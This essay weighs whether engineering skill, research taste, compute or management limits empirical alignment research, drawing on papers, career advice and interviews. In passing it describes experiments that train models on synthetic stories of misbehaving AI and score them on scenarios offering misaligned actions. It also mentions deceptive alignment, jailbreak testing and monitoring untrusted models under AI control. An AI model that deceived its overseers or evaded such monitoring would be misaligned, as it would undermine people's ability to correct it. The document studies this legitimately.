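# Is engineering skill the binding constraint on empirical alignment research?

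## What it means for engineering to be the binding constraint

Empirical alignment researchers run experiments on AI models to learn whether the models do what people intend and how to make them do so. People in the field disagree about what holds it back. Andy Jones, an engineer at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in 2021 that a shortage of great engineers limited the company's safety work. Others hold that the scarcer skill is research taste, which is judgement about which problems to work on, which experiments to run and what the results mean. The disagreement matters because safety organisations and their funders have to decide whom to look for.

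An input to research is the binding constraint when spending a little more on it would raise useful output more than spending the same amount on any other input. This is stricter than the everyday meaning of "bottleneck". Applying this definition requires knowing what the inputs are, and a single experiment uses most of them.

### One experiment from question to result

Language models learn from text that includes a lot of writing about machines that deceive people or seize power. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) asked whether such writing makes a model behave worse. The question came from essays by Alex Turner and others, who had suggested that gloomy predictions about AI might be self-fulfilling in this way. Choosing this question over others was an act of problem choice, the part of research taste that concerns what to study.

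Experimental taste is the skill of designing experiments and interpreting their results once the question is fixed. For example, Tice and colleagues compared four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other. The team tested the models on 4,174 short scenarios, each offering an aligned and a misaligned action. They generated no matching training documents for 1,503 of the scenarios, so that they could tell whether a model had learned anything beyond the scenarios it had read about. They put every question in eight formats, four wordings in two orders, because small models often favour whichever option comes first. They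 also used their computing power to train several weak models instead of fewer strong ones, giving up realistic tests of complex misbehaviour for a wider comparison of training data.

Research engineering means building and running the code, data pipelines and distributed systems that an experiment needs. Here it included a filter that flagged 9.3% of the main training data, a pipeline that produced nearly 15 million synthetic documents, and training runs spread over 256 processors. The team used open-source distributed training software from EleutherAI and other groups, so it did not have to hire engineers to do that large amount of work.

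Computing power also limited the project. Each model took about 20,000 processor-hours and cost about $35,000, and the team could not afford to repeat runs with different random starting points, so it could not say how much its results would vary by chance. Model access, meaning permission to use, inspect or retrain particular models, limited this project less, because the team could train small models openly and use a commercial one, Claude Opus 4.5, to write the test questions. Other projects depend on it more. In a 2026 recruiting post for its AGI Safety and Alignment Team, Google DeepMind lists access to frontier models, and to information about how they were made, among the reasons to join. Outsiders can get some of this through donations. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), a later project from the same group as *Alignment Pretraining*, ran on a donated cluster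 and used credits from OpenAI and Anthropic to generate data and grade answers.

That group is Geodesic Research, a non-profit in Cambridge, England. It also has advisers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, including Turner, who help choose its directions and design its experiments. This supervision lets less experienced researchers rely on the judgement of more experienced ones. The advisers know, for instance, what evidence would persuade a company to adopt a technique.

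The ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on extra documents about well-behaved AI. On scenarios without matching documents, the rate fell from 40% to 6%. Documents about badly behaved AI raised the overall rate only from 45% to 51%, and did not raise it on the unmatched scenarios. Surprisingly, after further training for helpfulness and safety, the model that had read the extra documents about badly behaved AI chose misaligned actions less often than the ordinary one (21% against 34% when both were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless). Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier to train away later. Someone had to judge whether this pattern undermined the hypothesis or refined it, which more coding could not settle.

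Another finding was that adding the documents only during midtraining, roughly the last tenth of the process, brought most of the benefit. Geodesic Research has since moved away from full training runs, which lets it start from larger models that other people have already trained. A well-chosen comparison thus reduced the need for more computing power.

In their acknowledgements, Tice and colleagues write that the paper would not have materialised without the essays, or without the open-source software, and they credit donated computing power with making the research possible. These statements can all be true, because each input was necessary, but they don't show which input the team should have wanted more of.

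### Engineers and scientists

Research scientists usually come up with original ideas, and research engineers set up and run the experiments that test them. The guide *Research scientist vs. research engineer* describes the roles this way, but notes that some teams make no distinction between them. It also says that scientist posts typically require a doctorate or lead authorship of papers at top conferences.

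Alignment teams at the large companies are mostly of that sort. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* is a single job posting for people who could call themselves "both a scientist and an engineer". The work ranges from building tools that test jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, to contributing ideas and text to papers. Google DeepMind likewise recruits for one role, "member of technical staff", in which some people lean towards engineering and others towards science. Some of its posts depend mainly on engineering skill, but it expects every researcher to be a fairly skilled engineer. Its idea of engineering skill has also changed, as candidates may now use AI coding agents in all engineering interviews, and the team expects most of those who decline to fail.

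Research and engineering roles overlap because the tasks do. During midtraining, Tice and colleagues saw misalignment drop in a model that was still being trained on documents about misaligned AI. Such a result could be a discovery or a bug. They had to understand both the code and the hypothesis to look for a fault in their set-up, and they found no obvious one. Often the same people do both the research and the engineering. According to the contributions statement of *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), another alignment paper, three people led the project and the writing and ran the vast majority of the experiments, while senior supervisors shaped the vision.

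Job titles are therefore a poor guide to which input an organisation lacks. MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, sorts people by what they contribute. Iterators execute experiments on an existing agenda, Connectors create new agendas, and Amplifiers manage and support research. An Iterator still needs experimental taste, so even this scheme does not separate engineering from judgement.

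Production implementation is a separate kind of engineering. It means adding a safety measure to a deployed model without harming its other functions. Google DeepMind expects a growing fraction of its safety team's effort to go to this work. A company may be badly short of people who can do it and still have all the engineers its experiments can use, so a shortage in production is weak evidence of a shortage in research.

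### The test

Suppose a team's useful output is Y, and it can buy more of several inputs. The gain from one more unit of input i is ∂Y/∂xᵢ, the rate at which output rises as that input alone increases. If a unit costs cᵢ, the binding constraint is the input for which

(∂Y/∂xᵢ) / cᵢ

is largest. The division by cost matters. Almost any team would do more with another engineer, and almost any team would do more with another thousand processors, so the fact that an input would help says little until one knows what else the money could have bought.

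As a rough illustration from public figures, Anthropic advertised its alignment role at a base salary of $315,000 to $340,000. At $35,000 a model, one such salary would pay for about nine complete training runs like those in *Alignment Pretraining*. A group should prefer the engineer if it has nobody free to design or analyse nine more runs, but it might do better with the runs if its code already works and it cannot tell whether its results are due to chance. The better choice also changes as a team grows, since the tenth engineer usually adds less than the second.

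When Geodesic Research sought $450,000 to cover six months of work, it wrote, "Staffing, not compute, is our bottleneck." The claim is plausible because Geodesic had about $500,000 worth of donated computing time for the first quarter of 2026, enough for about fourteen full runs at the cost of its earlier ones. This is nearly the right form for a claim about a binding constraint, but "staffing" covers several inputs. About $330,000 of the request was for the salaries of three researchers who combined engineering with judgement, and the other $120,000 was for someone to manage operations.

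Research taste is the hardest input to include in such a comparison because it has no market price. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, a benchmark of research judgement in AI models, propose measuring it by the computing time a person or AI model needs to reach a given result. If an expert needs 40 processor-hours and someone else needs 20, the second has twice the experimental taste by this measure. Doubling taste is then worth as much as doubling the computing power available for experiments, which does have a price. This exchange rate holds only for the tasks, budget and human experts used to measure it. It is also based on time on one machine, and a longer run allows more rounds of learning from results, whereas a bigger cluster only allows more experiments in each round. Because every participant is given the same problem, the benchmark doesn't measure the ability to choose a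 better one.

### Why a large share of the time is not enough

People often infer that engineering is binding from the hours it consumes. There is something in this. If engineering takes a fraction p of a project's time and becomes s times faster, while everything else stays the same, the whole project speeds up by

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

a formula known in computing as Amdahl's law. With p at 60% and s at 5, the speed-up is 1/(0.4 + 0.6/5), or 1.92. A ten-week project with six weeks of engineering now has 1.2 weeks of it, and finishes in 5.2 weeks. Even infinitely fast engineering would leave the other four weeks, so the speed-up can never exceed 2.5.

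As engineering gets faster, speeding it up further saves less time. At the start, doubling the speed of engineering saves three weeks, and doubling the speed of everything else saves two. After the fivefold improvement in engineering speed, doubling it again saves only 0.6 weeks, while doubling the speed of everything else still saves two. An assessment that engineering is the best place to save time can therefore be correct one year and out of date the next.

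The formula does not account for what a fivefold improvement requires or whether the project deserved ten weeks. A team gains very little by running nearly twice as many experiments on an unimportant question. Time records can also be misleading about the source of a delay. When a researcher designs an experiment badly and an engineer spends a month rebuilding it, the month is recorded as engineering. Some delays come from neither the researcher nor the engineer. A model that needs 20,000 processor-hours takes more than three days on 256 processors, and writing the experiment's code faster does not shorten that wait.

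### Vacancies and backlogs

An unfilled vacancy shows that an employer cannot find the person it wants on the terms it offers, but the missing quality may not be engineering skill. Google DeepMind looks for commitment to the team's mission, initiative and an ability to work with others, and its hiring process usually takes at least a couple of months. A slow search there could reflect any of these requirements or the hiring process itself. Conversely, an employer that cannot recognise research taste in an application has no good way to advertise for it, so there could be a severe shortage of taste without any vacancy for it.

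Whether a long backlog of experiments shows that engineering is the binding constraint depends on how many of those experiments are worth running. Suppose a team has ten ideas, three of them good, and enough engineering capacity to run six. If it chooses at random, it can expect 6 × 0.3 = 1.8 good results. With 25% more capacity, it runs 7.5 projects on average and expects 2.25 good results, a gain of 0.45. If it instead keeps its old capacity and learns to choose perfectly, it runs all three good ideas and gains 1.2.

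If eight of the ten ideas are good, random choice gives 4.8 good results. The extra capacity adds 1.2, and so does perfect selection, which fills all six places with good ideas.

| Good ideas in ten | Good results from six random choices | Gain from 25% more capacity | Gain from perfect selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.8 | 0.45 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 3.6 | 0.9 | 2.4 |
| 8 | 4.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 9 | 5.4 | 1.35 | 0.6 |
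| 10 | 6.0 | 1.5 | 0 |

With these numbers, extra capacity is the better choice only when more than eight ideas in ten are good. Unless most of a backlog is worth doing, it doesn't show that engineering is the binding constraint.

The comparison favours taste, because no team can buy perfect selection, and certainly not for the cost of a quarter more engineering. A fairer comparison is with a partial improvement in selection. In the first case, the team's choices would have to move three-eighths of the way from random to perfect (0.45/1.2) to match the extra capacity. If the same money buys a bigger improvement than that, the team should spend it on taste. If good taste is slow to teach and hard to hire, the money may not buy that much improvement, and engineering could be the better purchase even with a mediocre backlog.

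The example also assumes that the number of engineers limits the team to six projects. If computing power sets the limit instead, adding another engineer does not increase the number of experiments.

### Where the model breaks down

The arithmetic treats skills as separate quantities, but in research they affect each other. If three ideas in ten are good, extra capacity adds nothing for a team that already chooses perfectly, because the team already runs all three. If eight are good, it adds 1.5 good results, compared with 1.2 for a team choosing at random. Better taste can therefore raise the value of engineering or eliminate it, depending on the supply of good ideas. Engineering also affects taste, because a researcher who sees the outcome of an experiment in a day learns which hunches to trust sooner than one who waits a month. This is perhaps the best reason to think that engineering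 matters even when few ideas in the backlog are good.

A researcher with good taste may also come up with an eleventh idea that is better than the other ten, in which case the example understates the value of taste. Some people have both taste and engineering skill, as the three people who led *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* evidently did. Hiring such a person adds both, so nobody can tell afterwards which one made the difference.

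In the example, each idea is either good or not, and someone can in principle tell which, but even experienced researchers disagree about real proposals. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how much they agree when comparing two proposals for AI safety research. Estimated agreement was only 77%, where chance would give 50%, even though the researchers had discussed their disagreements and revised their scores, and the final set of 92 pairs kept only judgements they held with strong confidence. Agreement also doesn't show that the researchers are right, because a whole field can share a mistaken view of what is important. This uncertainty applies to any claim about the marginal value of an input, whichever side makes it.

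### What different kinds of evidence could show

A research lead who can name experiments that the team believed in but dropped for lack of engineers offers real evidence of a shortage. But that evidence depends on the lead's judgment of the backlog. A lead with poor research taste will think most of the backlog is worth running and will sincerely report a shortage of engineers. Interviews with many employers depend less on any one person's view, and salaries or applicant numbers show how scarce a skill is at a given price, but neither these sources nor a lead's report measures what the next hire would add.

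The history of a result can show what the result needed and who supplied it. Useful cases include scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size, data or computing power; reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model against a reward learned from people's comparisons of outputs; and sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of a few interpretable features. It is easier to learn from history whether an input was necessary than how much more of it would have helped, and successes tend to be recorded more than failures. A sound idea that waited years for someone able to build it would be strong evidence that engineering is the constraint. The evidence would point strongly to taste if capable engineers had spent years on a question that turned out to matter little.

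Controlled tests come closest to measuring a marginal gain. Jaffe and Sherburn give every participant the same coding agent, so differences in results reflect judgement about experiments. But they chose tasks with quick feedback and easily checked scores, which much of alignment research lacks.

AI systems that write research code provide something like a natural experiment, because they greatly increase the supply of engineering. If engineering had been the binding constraint, useful alignment results should have increased markedly once that supply grew, up to the limit set by the remaining work, and researchers should have begun to complain of other shortages. More papers without more useful results would suggest that the constraint is research taste. But the same systems also propose ideas and design experiments, so a rise in output would not by itself show which kind of help caused it.

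## What research leads and career advisers say

The usual source for the claim that a shortage of engineers limits alignment research is Jones's *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers* (2021), a recruiting appeal for Anthropic, then in its first year. Jones acknowledged that the company also wanted more researchers and operations staff, but he put engineers first, and several other safety organisations had told him they did too.

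### Jones's argument from GPT-3

OpenAI released the language model GPT-3 in May 2020, and it did surprisingly well at many tasks. Jones thought it might already have some of the problems people feared in later systems, though he did not argue that it was itself a grave danger. He thought solving those problems in GPT-3 might help to solve them later, which would let safety researchers run experiments as well as reason about systems that did not exist yet. These experiments needed a lot of custom software, and a single project could take several hundred thousand lines of code, or even millions. Few people in AI safety had learned to build software on that scale, because they had had little use for it until about eighteen months earlier.

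On this account, the shortage arose because the field suddenly changed its methods after recruiting people for a different kind of work. Engineering skill could plausibly become the binding constraint in this way, and the account also suggests that the shortage would ease as the field hired. But it assumes that the faults of GPT-3 reveal something important about far more capable systems. Anyone who thinks they reveal little will put a low value on the experiments, and so on the engineers who run them.

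Jones suggested that readers ask themselves whether they could, with a few weeks' work, add a feature to a major machine-learning library such as PyTorch or fix a serious bug in it. He said that all of Anthropic's engineers had been great software engineers before they came to AI safety and were easy to get on with, and that these were the only firm requirements. Experience of distributed systems, ease with research papers and a speciality such as security were welcome but optional, and several of the engineers had one of them or none. He also listed caring about AI safety as optional, although he had complained of a shortage of "aligned" engineers. When a reader asked whether Anthropic would want a great engineer who was sceptical about the alignment problem, the reply was yes. So the scarce skill was general software engineering. Jones thought that someone comfortable with the mathematics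 could learn enough machine learning in a few months of full-time study.

Anthropic drew no hard line between engineering and research, and Jones thought the line was fading at every industrial lab he knew. Researchers used to write a quick prototype and hand it to engineers to clean up, but a prototype that runs on a large model needs serious engineering from the first day. Jones believed the older view of the roles led good engineers to apply for research posts, where employers judged them on their weaker skills. As evidence that the roles had merged, he pointed out that the GPT-3 paper's first two authors were engineers. Some of Anthropic's purest engineers spent weeks studying learning curves, which plot a model's progress during training, and trying out variations in model design. One of its purest researchers had spent a week rewriting the protocol that programs on different machines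 use to call each other.

These anecdotes support the point about merged roles, but they make it harder to say that engineering skill in particular was scarce. A person who studies learning curves for weeks and decides what to try next is using experimental taste. If that was a normal part of the job, each new engineer brought Anthropic some of both skills, and we can't tell from Jones's evidence which skill was scarce.

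### What his readers objected to

Many of the comments under *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers* came from engineers who could not take up the offer. One lived in Ukraine, and another was raising a child and could only work part-time from home. Anthropic sponsored visas but required people to work in person, and did not expect that to change in the foreseeable future. The shortage was therefore partly of engineers willing to live where the company was.

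Others doubted that employers were short of applicants. One reader had just been rejected by Anthropic, though for a research post. A self-taught programmer described four frustrating years of trying to get into the field. Redwood Research, a safety non-profit, had just received about 500 applications for 30 places on a machine-learning course, and it regretted turning away many people who seemed promising. An engineer with more than five years' experience asked how to get from average to the standard Jones wanted, and pointed out that the guide Jones recommended was for people with no experience.

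A field can reject hundreds of capable programmers and still be short of great ones. But if the rejected applicants could have reached the standard with some training, the constraint was instead a shortage of people to train and manage them.

One reader asked why work at such a company should reduce risk on balance, given that some people thought OpenAI had increased it. The objection matters because a binding constraint is defined here in terms of useful output. If the infrastructure an engineer builds for safety experiments also speeds up the development of more dangerous models, counting the experiments overstates the useful output.

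An employee of Cohere, another AI company, agreed that technical talent was a major bottleneck for its growing safety team. But the employee described the team as focused on making Cohere's deployed models safe, which is largely production implementation. Jones was writing about software for experiments, so the two were reporting different shortages.

### How career advice changed

80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, was encouraging engineers to enter the field three years before Jones. In its *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness* (2018), Catherine Olsson, then an engineer at the research group Google Brain, explained that coding experiments could answer some safety questions better than abstract mathematics could, so some teams wanted more engineers. Her benchmark for software skill was passing a Google engineering interview. For jobs that required machine learning,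 she advised spending at least 200 hours implementing and debugging known algorithms, and told readers they didn't need to do any original research.

Olsson's example was Daniel Ziegler, a strong software engineer with only basic knowledge of machine learning. He and a housemate spent about six weeks reading 20 to 30 papers on reinforcement learning and writing their own versions of the main algorithms, which took two to ten days each. OpenAI's safety team then hired him as an engineer. In the podcast that accompanied the guide, 80,000 Hours contrasted those six weeks with the six years that a doctorate might have taken him. Olsson described a demand for engineers and a quick way to meet it, but she did not argue that engineers were scarcer than people with good questions.

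The day Jones published his appeal, Benjamin Todd (2021) posted 80,000 Hours' standing advice on the same career in *AI Safety researcher career review*. Under that advice, researchers direct the programme and engineers build what it needs, and engineering is a good alternative for people who don't want to be research scientists. Jones, by contrast, put engineers first. By February 2022, 80,000 Hours had added a note to Olsson's guide saying that the need for software engineers seemed even greater than in 2018, with Jones cited as the example. The note also said that readers needed less knowledge of AI safety than the guide implied. 80,000 Hours thanked Jones and several other engineers for their help with its *Software engineering career review*, published the same month. The change in advice therefore partly repeated Jones's own testimony and shouldn't count as independent evidence.

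In July 2023, 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research career review* divided the work differently, between research leads, who propose projects and set direction, and contributors, who carry the research out. Contributors need to be very good programmers, while leads program less and need stronger research taste. 80,000 Hours judged that lead roles were probably higher-impact in general, but thought personal fit mattered more. The current version, *AI safety technical research*, keeps that judgement. It still encourages strong software engineers to apply for contributor roles at once, and still repeats Jones's test, which dates from before AI agents could do much of such a task themselves. It reports a strong need for both researchers and engineers, and attributes the difficulty of getting a job to a shortage of managers.

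Two newer 80,000 Hours reviews cover other roles. *Building the field of AI safety* treats developing talent and infrastructure as one of the field's toughest bottlenecks, because many qualified people prefer to do the research directly. *Scaling organisations making AI go well career review* lists chief operating officers, chiefs of staff, recruiting leads and programme managers among the posts that growing organisations struggle to fill. The advice has not turned against engineers, but it now includes so many other shortages that the need for engineers no longer stands out as it did in early 2022. Because 80,000 Hours tries to direct people to the roles where they are most lacking, its advice may also have reduced the shortage of engineers it described.

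### Shah on getting ideas into Gemini

Rohin Shah leads the AGI Safety and Alignment team at Google DeepMind. Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours interviewed him in an episode recorded on 4 December 2025. When asked which roles and skills were hardest to find, Shah said that his team has plenty of ideas and knows what it needs to do, but that implementing the ideas is harder.

He explains that Google DeepMind has to produce a single set of weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, for each version of Gemini. That model has to follow instructions, behave safely, respond quickly, speak many languages and satisfy perhaps a hundred constraints in total. A change that makes it safer can unexpectedly damage something else, so every change needs a lot of checking, and the company can make only a few of the many helpful safety changes at a time. Filters outside the model are easier to update,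 but they cannot solve every problem.

Shah said that over the previous year or two this had shifted his team's needs from people who look for the ideal method and write a paper about it towards people who would do "the obvious thing and land it". The team therefore needed more software engineering relative to machine-learning research. He added that conceptual ability and research taste still mattered, because a team that adds a safety measure has to build good evaluations of it and avoid tuning the measure to pass them.

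Shah and Jones both reported a need for software engineers, but for different work. Jones wanted people to build the systems on which researchers run experiments, and more of them would have meant more experiments. Shah wanted people to take known safety measures through product development. Hiring another engineer for that work may make Gemini safer without producing any new finding. That could well be the more valuable use of the money, but Shah's account is weak evidence about the binding constraint on empirical research. It suggests that research results were accumulating faster than the company could use them.

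The same interview contains two reasons to doubt that ideas are plentiful. Shah argued against firm safety commitments by companies, using pretraining data as his example. Two or three years earlier, many people wanted to add writing about alignment to that data to make models better at helping with alignment research. By late 2025 the prevailing opinion was nearly the opposite, that filtering such writing out might stop a model from picking up the character of a malicious AI or learning how its developers planned to restrain it. A team that had efficiently added this writing in 2023, when doing so seemed the obvious measure, would have done something its own field now advises against. Tice and colleagues have since found that the effect depends on whether the added documents show AI behaving well or badly, which neither side had established.

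Wiblin also asked which outside research had been most useful to Google DeepMind. Shah chose Redwood Research's work on AI control, which means keeping an AI system from doing harm even if it has bad goals. His team had always planned to monitor its models, but Redwood gave it a conceptual framework for thinking about how well monitoring works, in particular the distinction between models that developers can trust and models that they cannot.

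### Africa's four kinds of work

David Africa makes the opposing case in detail in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (March 2026), an essay on how a team that does research and makes grants should plan. He asks how soon AI will take over each part of alignment research. He expects this to happen sooner for tasks that people can specify clearly and check easily, that give quick feedback, that have plenty of training data, and that draw on few fields. Because these properties tend to occur together, he sorts the tasks into four categories.

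| Category | Examples from alignment | Africa's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| A. Specified technical execution | Training a sparse autoencoder with given settings; running standard tests on a new model | AI does nearly all of it within 6 to 12 months |
| B. Open-ended technical work within one field | Working out what a feature inside a model represents; designing a test for flattery of users | Steady progress, with no wall likely soon |
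| C. Formalisation | Defining deceptive alignment precisely enough to test for it | AI helps perhaps twofold as a sparring partner, with no step change within 18 months |
| D. Conceptual and strategic judgement | Deciding whether a research direction is worth pursuing | Probably the last to go |

Africa places the bottleneck mainly in category C, the work of turning a vague concern into a precise question. For example, deceptive alignment is the worry that a model will behave well in training while pursuing a different goal. A programmer can write a test for it in an afternoon, but someone must first decide what behaviour would count as evidence of it and what would only look like it. In three of the five research agendas he considers, researchers explicitly report that they have not found the right precise questions. In this report's terms, category C lies between problem choice and experimental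 taste, and category D is mostly problem choice.

He therefore advises organisations to stop hiring or funding people mainly for category A, except those who build tools for directing AI systems or are unusually good at getting work out of them. He says grants should go to categories B and C. He also thinks, with low confidence, that organisations should hire many people with good taste.

The essay's best example is debate, a method in which AI systems argue opposing sides so that a judge can find the truth more easily. Google DeepMind has worked on it with very strong people and access to automation, but progress has been slow. Fast, competent coding did not remove the team's obstacles, which included a lack of good benchmarks to improve against and problems that were hard to foresee, such as juries whose members made correlated judgements.

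The evidence that AI is taking over category A is much stronger than the evidence that category C is binding. Africa admits that numerical evidence on formalisation is thin. The figure of three agendas out of five comes from a small sample, one team's portfolio, and an agenda without a precise question may simply be a poor agenda. He also concedes that AI might acquire taste through reasoning and search, and that better ways of checking claims about alignment would move formalisation towards category B.

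Africa's category A is narrower than what Jones called engineering. It covers defined tasks, such as training an autoencoder to a specification, whereas designing a million-line system that many researchers will use for experiments they have not yet thought of is open-ended and closer to category B. Someone could therefore accept all of his forecasts and still want a few people of the kind Jones described.

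He also argues that choosing good research directions becomes more valuable as execution gets cheaper. When the price of an input falls, teams buy more of it because the same money goes further. Eventually another unit adds little, and teams are limited by whatever they cannot buy as easily. Africa thinks this will probably be judgement. It could also be computing power, since every additional experiment needs it.

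### Two reported remarks by Greenblatt

Africa, who draws partly on conversations, reports two remarks by Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, that seem to conflict. Greenblatt calls "smart executors" a key labour bottleneck (under category B), but he names a lack of taste, and of views about what to pursue, as the primary bottleneck to alignment (under category D).

The remarks are second-hand and lack context, so they are weak evidence for either side. They may also be compatible. One is about smart people executing open-ended work, which takes experimental taste as well as engineering skill, and the other is about choosing problems. On this reading, Greenblatt thinks the field lacks both people who can decide what to study and people who can be trusted to carry out a study once it is chosen, and both groups need to do more than write code.

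In *My picture of the present in AI* (April 2026), Greenblatt estimated that AI tools had made research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.4 times faster by the start of the year and about 1.6 times faster by April. If a ten-week project included six weeks of engineering, a 1.6-times speedup would cut the engineering to 3.75 weeks, still nearly half of the new total of 7.75 weeks. Models have improved since then, but when Africa advised against hiring for execution, he was relying on a forecast, and engineering still took up a good part of a researcher's time.

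### Nanda on learning taste

Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, has written a series of posts on how to do research, beginning with *How I Think About My Research Process*. He uses "research taste" broadly, to include gut feeling, explicit frameworks for reasoning, and the ability to have new ideas. Researchers use taste to decide, for example, whether an odd result is worth following up. He thinks talent is important, but that people largely learn taste and can learn it faster with the right mindset.

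Nanda's posts are more about strategy and tactics than about skills such as coding. That focus doesn't imply that the other skills are plentiful, although people sometimes cite him for the view that taste is what the field lacks. He does give a reason to think that the supply of taste can grow. How fast it grows probably depends on how quickly researchers get feedback. A researcher learns within days whether an odd result was a bug, but may need a year to learn whether a problem was worth choosing, and gets only a few such lessons in a career. Experimental taste should therefore be quicker to acquire than good problem choice. A shortage of taste could persist even if every researcher were able to learn it, because the people who have it would have little time to teach.

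### Wentworth on the problems people avoid

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, thinks most of the field is working on the wrong problems. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, published in late December 2024, he compares alignment researchers to the drunk in the joke who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there.

Wentworth's main explanation is selection. One newcomer, Alice, might spend a few months on the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when someone has tampered with the sensors it is judged by. She correctly sees that she is getting nowhere and moves to another field. Another newcomer, Bob, might spend the same months on debate and get some small results. He stays because he feels he is making progress and funders can see it, though nobody can easily measure whether his results make advanced AI any safer. After many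 such cases, most people in the field are working on things that were easy to make progress on. Wentworth adds that newcomers who glimpse a hard problem tend to flinch from it and then find reasons to do something easier.

He thinks the field needs people who can make headway on the hard problems, which he says takes roughly the ability and technical knowledge of a physics postdoc. He blames recruitment through student clubs for bringing in too many people below that level. He has tried training people and has concluded that nothing replaces years of technical study. Unlike Africa, he sees deep technical knowledge as the scarce input as much as judgement. He thinks a doctorate in machine learning usually does not supply that knowledge. He does not mean that only theorists can make progress. In a later update to his research plan, *The Plan*, he describes working on whatever blocks the most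 approaches. That has mostly meant natural abstraction, the idea that different minds tend to settle on the same high-level concepts.

If Wentworth is right, more engineers would do little good and might do harm, because they would help people like Bob produce more of the results that attract funding. But he assumes that the field is avoiding the important problems, and declines to argue the point in that essay. He also treats researchers' reasons for working on easier problems as rationalisations, which leaves them no way to show that he is wrong. He acknowledges that his selection story would fit equally well if the easy problems were the right ones to work on.

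### How much the testimony can show

Much of this disagreement is about the quality of the backlog, which determines whether the field needs more capacity or better selection. Shah sees many measures that would make models safer but only enough capacity to carry out a few. Wentworth thinks hardly any of the proposed experiments bear on the core problem. They disagree because of their beliefs about AI more than anything they have observed about staffing, so a survey of vacancies would not persuade either of them. Shah expects developers to see most problems coming and to deal with them through fairly ordinary machine-learning research, while Wentworth does not.

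The speakers also tend to report a shortage of what they provide. Jones was an engineer recruiting engineers. Africa describes strategic judgement as his team's core function, and Wentworth has spent years on the kind of technical study that he thinks others lack. They may all be right, since people often choose work because they think it is neglected, but the pattern is a reason to discount each of their views a little. Shah is a partial exception. He has worked on safety research since 2017 and leads a research team, yet he reported a growing need for people who would rather not do research. That makes his testimony about production more credible.

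The constraint also depends on the employer, so advice based on work at a large company may be wrong for a non-profit, and vice versa. A non-profit with no product doesn't face Shah's problem of making changes to Gemini. It may also be able to use open-source training software, as Geodesic Research did, instead of building its own infrastructure, as Anthropic had to in 2021. A large company has more engineers and computing power but can take on only a few safety changes at a time.

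Rich companies could have hired more engineers if the need was so great, and to some extent they have, so anyone who repeats Jones's claim today should have new evidence. This objection is weaker against the original claim because in 2021 Anthropic was small, wanted people in person, and set a bar that most applicants did not reach. A continuing need for engineers also doesn't necessarily mean that candidates are scarce. Google DeepMind was hiring less than Anthropic or OpenAI when Shah gave his interview, so his team may have been short of open positions as much as candidates.

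Jones compared engineers with other staff, which many people who speak of a bottleneck do not do. But he did not name the experiments that Anthropic had dropped for lack of engineers, or consider how much computing power the same salaries would have bought. Africa likewise did not compare the cost of finding a researcher with excellent taste with the cost of more execution. MATS's interviews with employers depend less on any one person's position, but they help answer the question only if the employers mean the same thing by "engineering".

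## What interviews with employers and hiring data show

MATS has twice interviewed employers about the people they want to hire. It began the first study to check a claim its staff often heard, that the field mainly lacked research leaders. For that study, *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), yams (an online name), Carson Jones of MATS and colleagues held 31 interviews in the winter and spring of 2024 with senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and others. Everyone spoke anonymously, and the study reports a consensus but not how many people held each view, so readers cannot tell how much they disagreed.

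### Whom employers wanted in 2024

The study introduced MATS's division of researchers into Iterators, who run experiments, Connectors, who create agendas, and Amplifiers, who manage and support research. An experienced Iterator can predict how an experiment will turn out and knows what to run next as soon as computing power is free. Connectors choose experiments based on their own ideas about how AI will behave. One of the study's examples is Turner, whose essays prompted *Alignment Pretraining*.

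| Type of organisation | First priority | Second priority |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at large AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical safety organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine-learning engineers |
| Technical safety organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

Engineers appear as a separate category only at the smallest organisations, where they rank second. An Iterator's work includes a lot of engineering, so this may not contradict Andy Jones. Nearly every role at the large companies required very strong software skills, because many developers cannot cope with a codebase of that size. A member of Anthropic's interpretability team commented that research engineers were more important than the study suggested, and MATS replied that a research engineer is more or less an Iterator with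 different technical requirements. The ranking therefore cannot separate demand for engineering from demand for experimental taste.

The study is more informative about the demand for ideas. The large companies had a long backlog of experiments, plus questions nobody had yet turned into experiments. Most small organisations had formed around one Connector's vision and had little use for a second. When asked whether another person with big ideas would help, one interviewee said the ideas would have to be really good, since plenty of people with big ideas did not have good ones. Funders wanted more proposals within a few established directions and fewer speculative new agendas.

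This evidence suggests that employers wanted execution more than new directions. One reader objected that asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need is a bit like asking a company how many CEOs it wants. An organisation already has a research direction, so a shortage of good directions in the field would not produce a vacancy. In the LessWrong discussion of *Talent needs in technical AI safety*, a critic complained that people confuse what current researchers say they could use with what it would take to solve alignment. MATS replied that by "talent needs" it meant the jobs and funding that existed, and that it was making no claim about which ones should exist. If Wentworth is right that most existing agendas avoid the hard problems, the employers' answers could be accurate and still be a poor guide to what limits useful output.

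### Fifty Iterators and ten managers

In the comments, MATS added that many interviewees had asked for something like 50 more Iterators, 10 Amplifiers to manage them and one or two Connectors. It thought each research agenda could probably absorb more than 100 Iterators if there were enough managers and, to a lesser extent, enough money. Most of the requested hires are Iterators, but an organisation whose managers are all fully occupied gets little from adding another Iterator now. The commenter from Anthropic's interpretability team said management was the most important role the team was hiring for, because a lack of managers would probably limit its growth.

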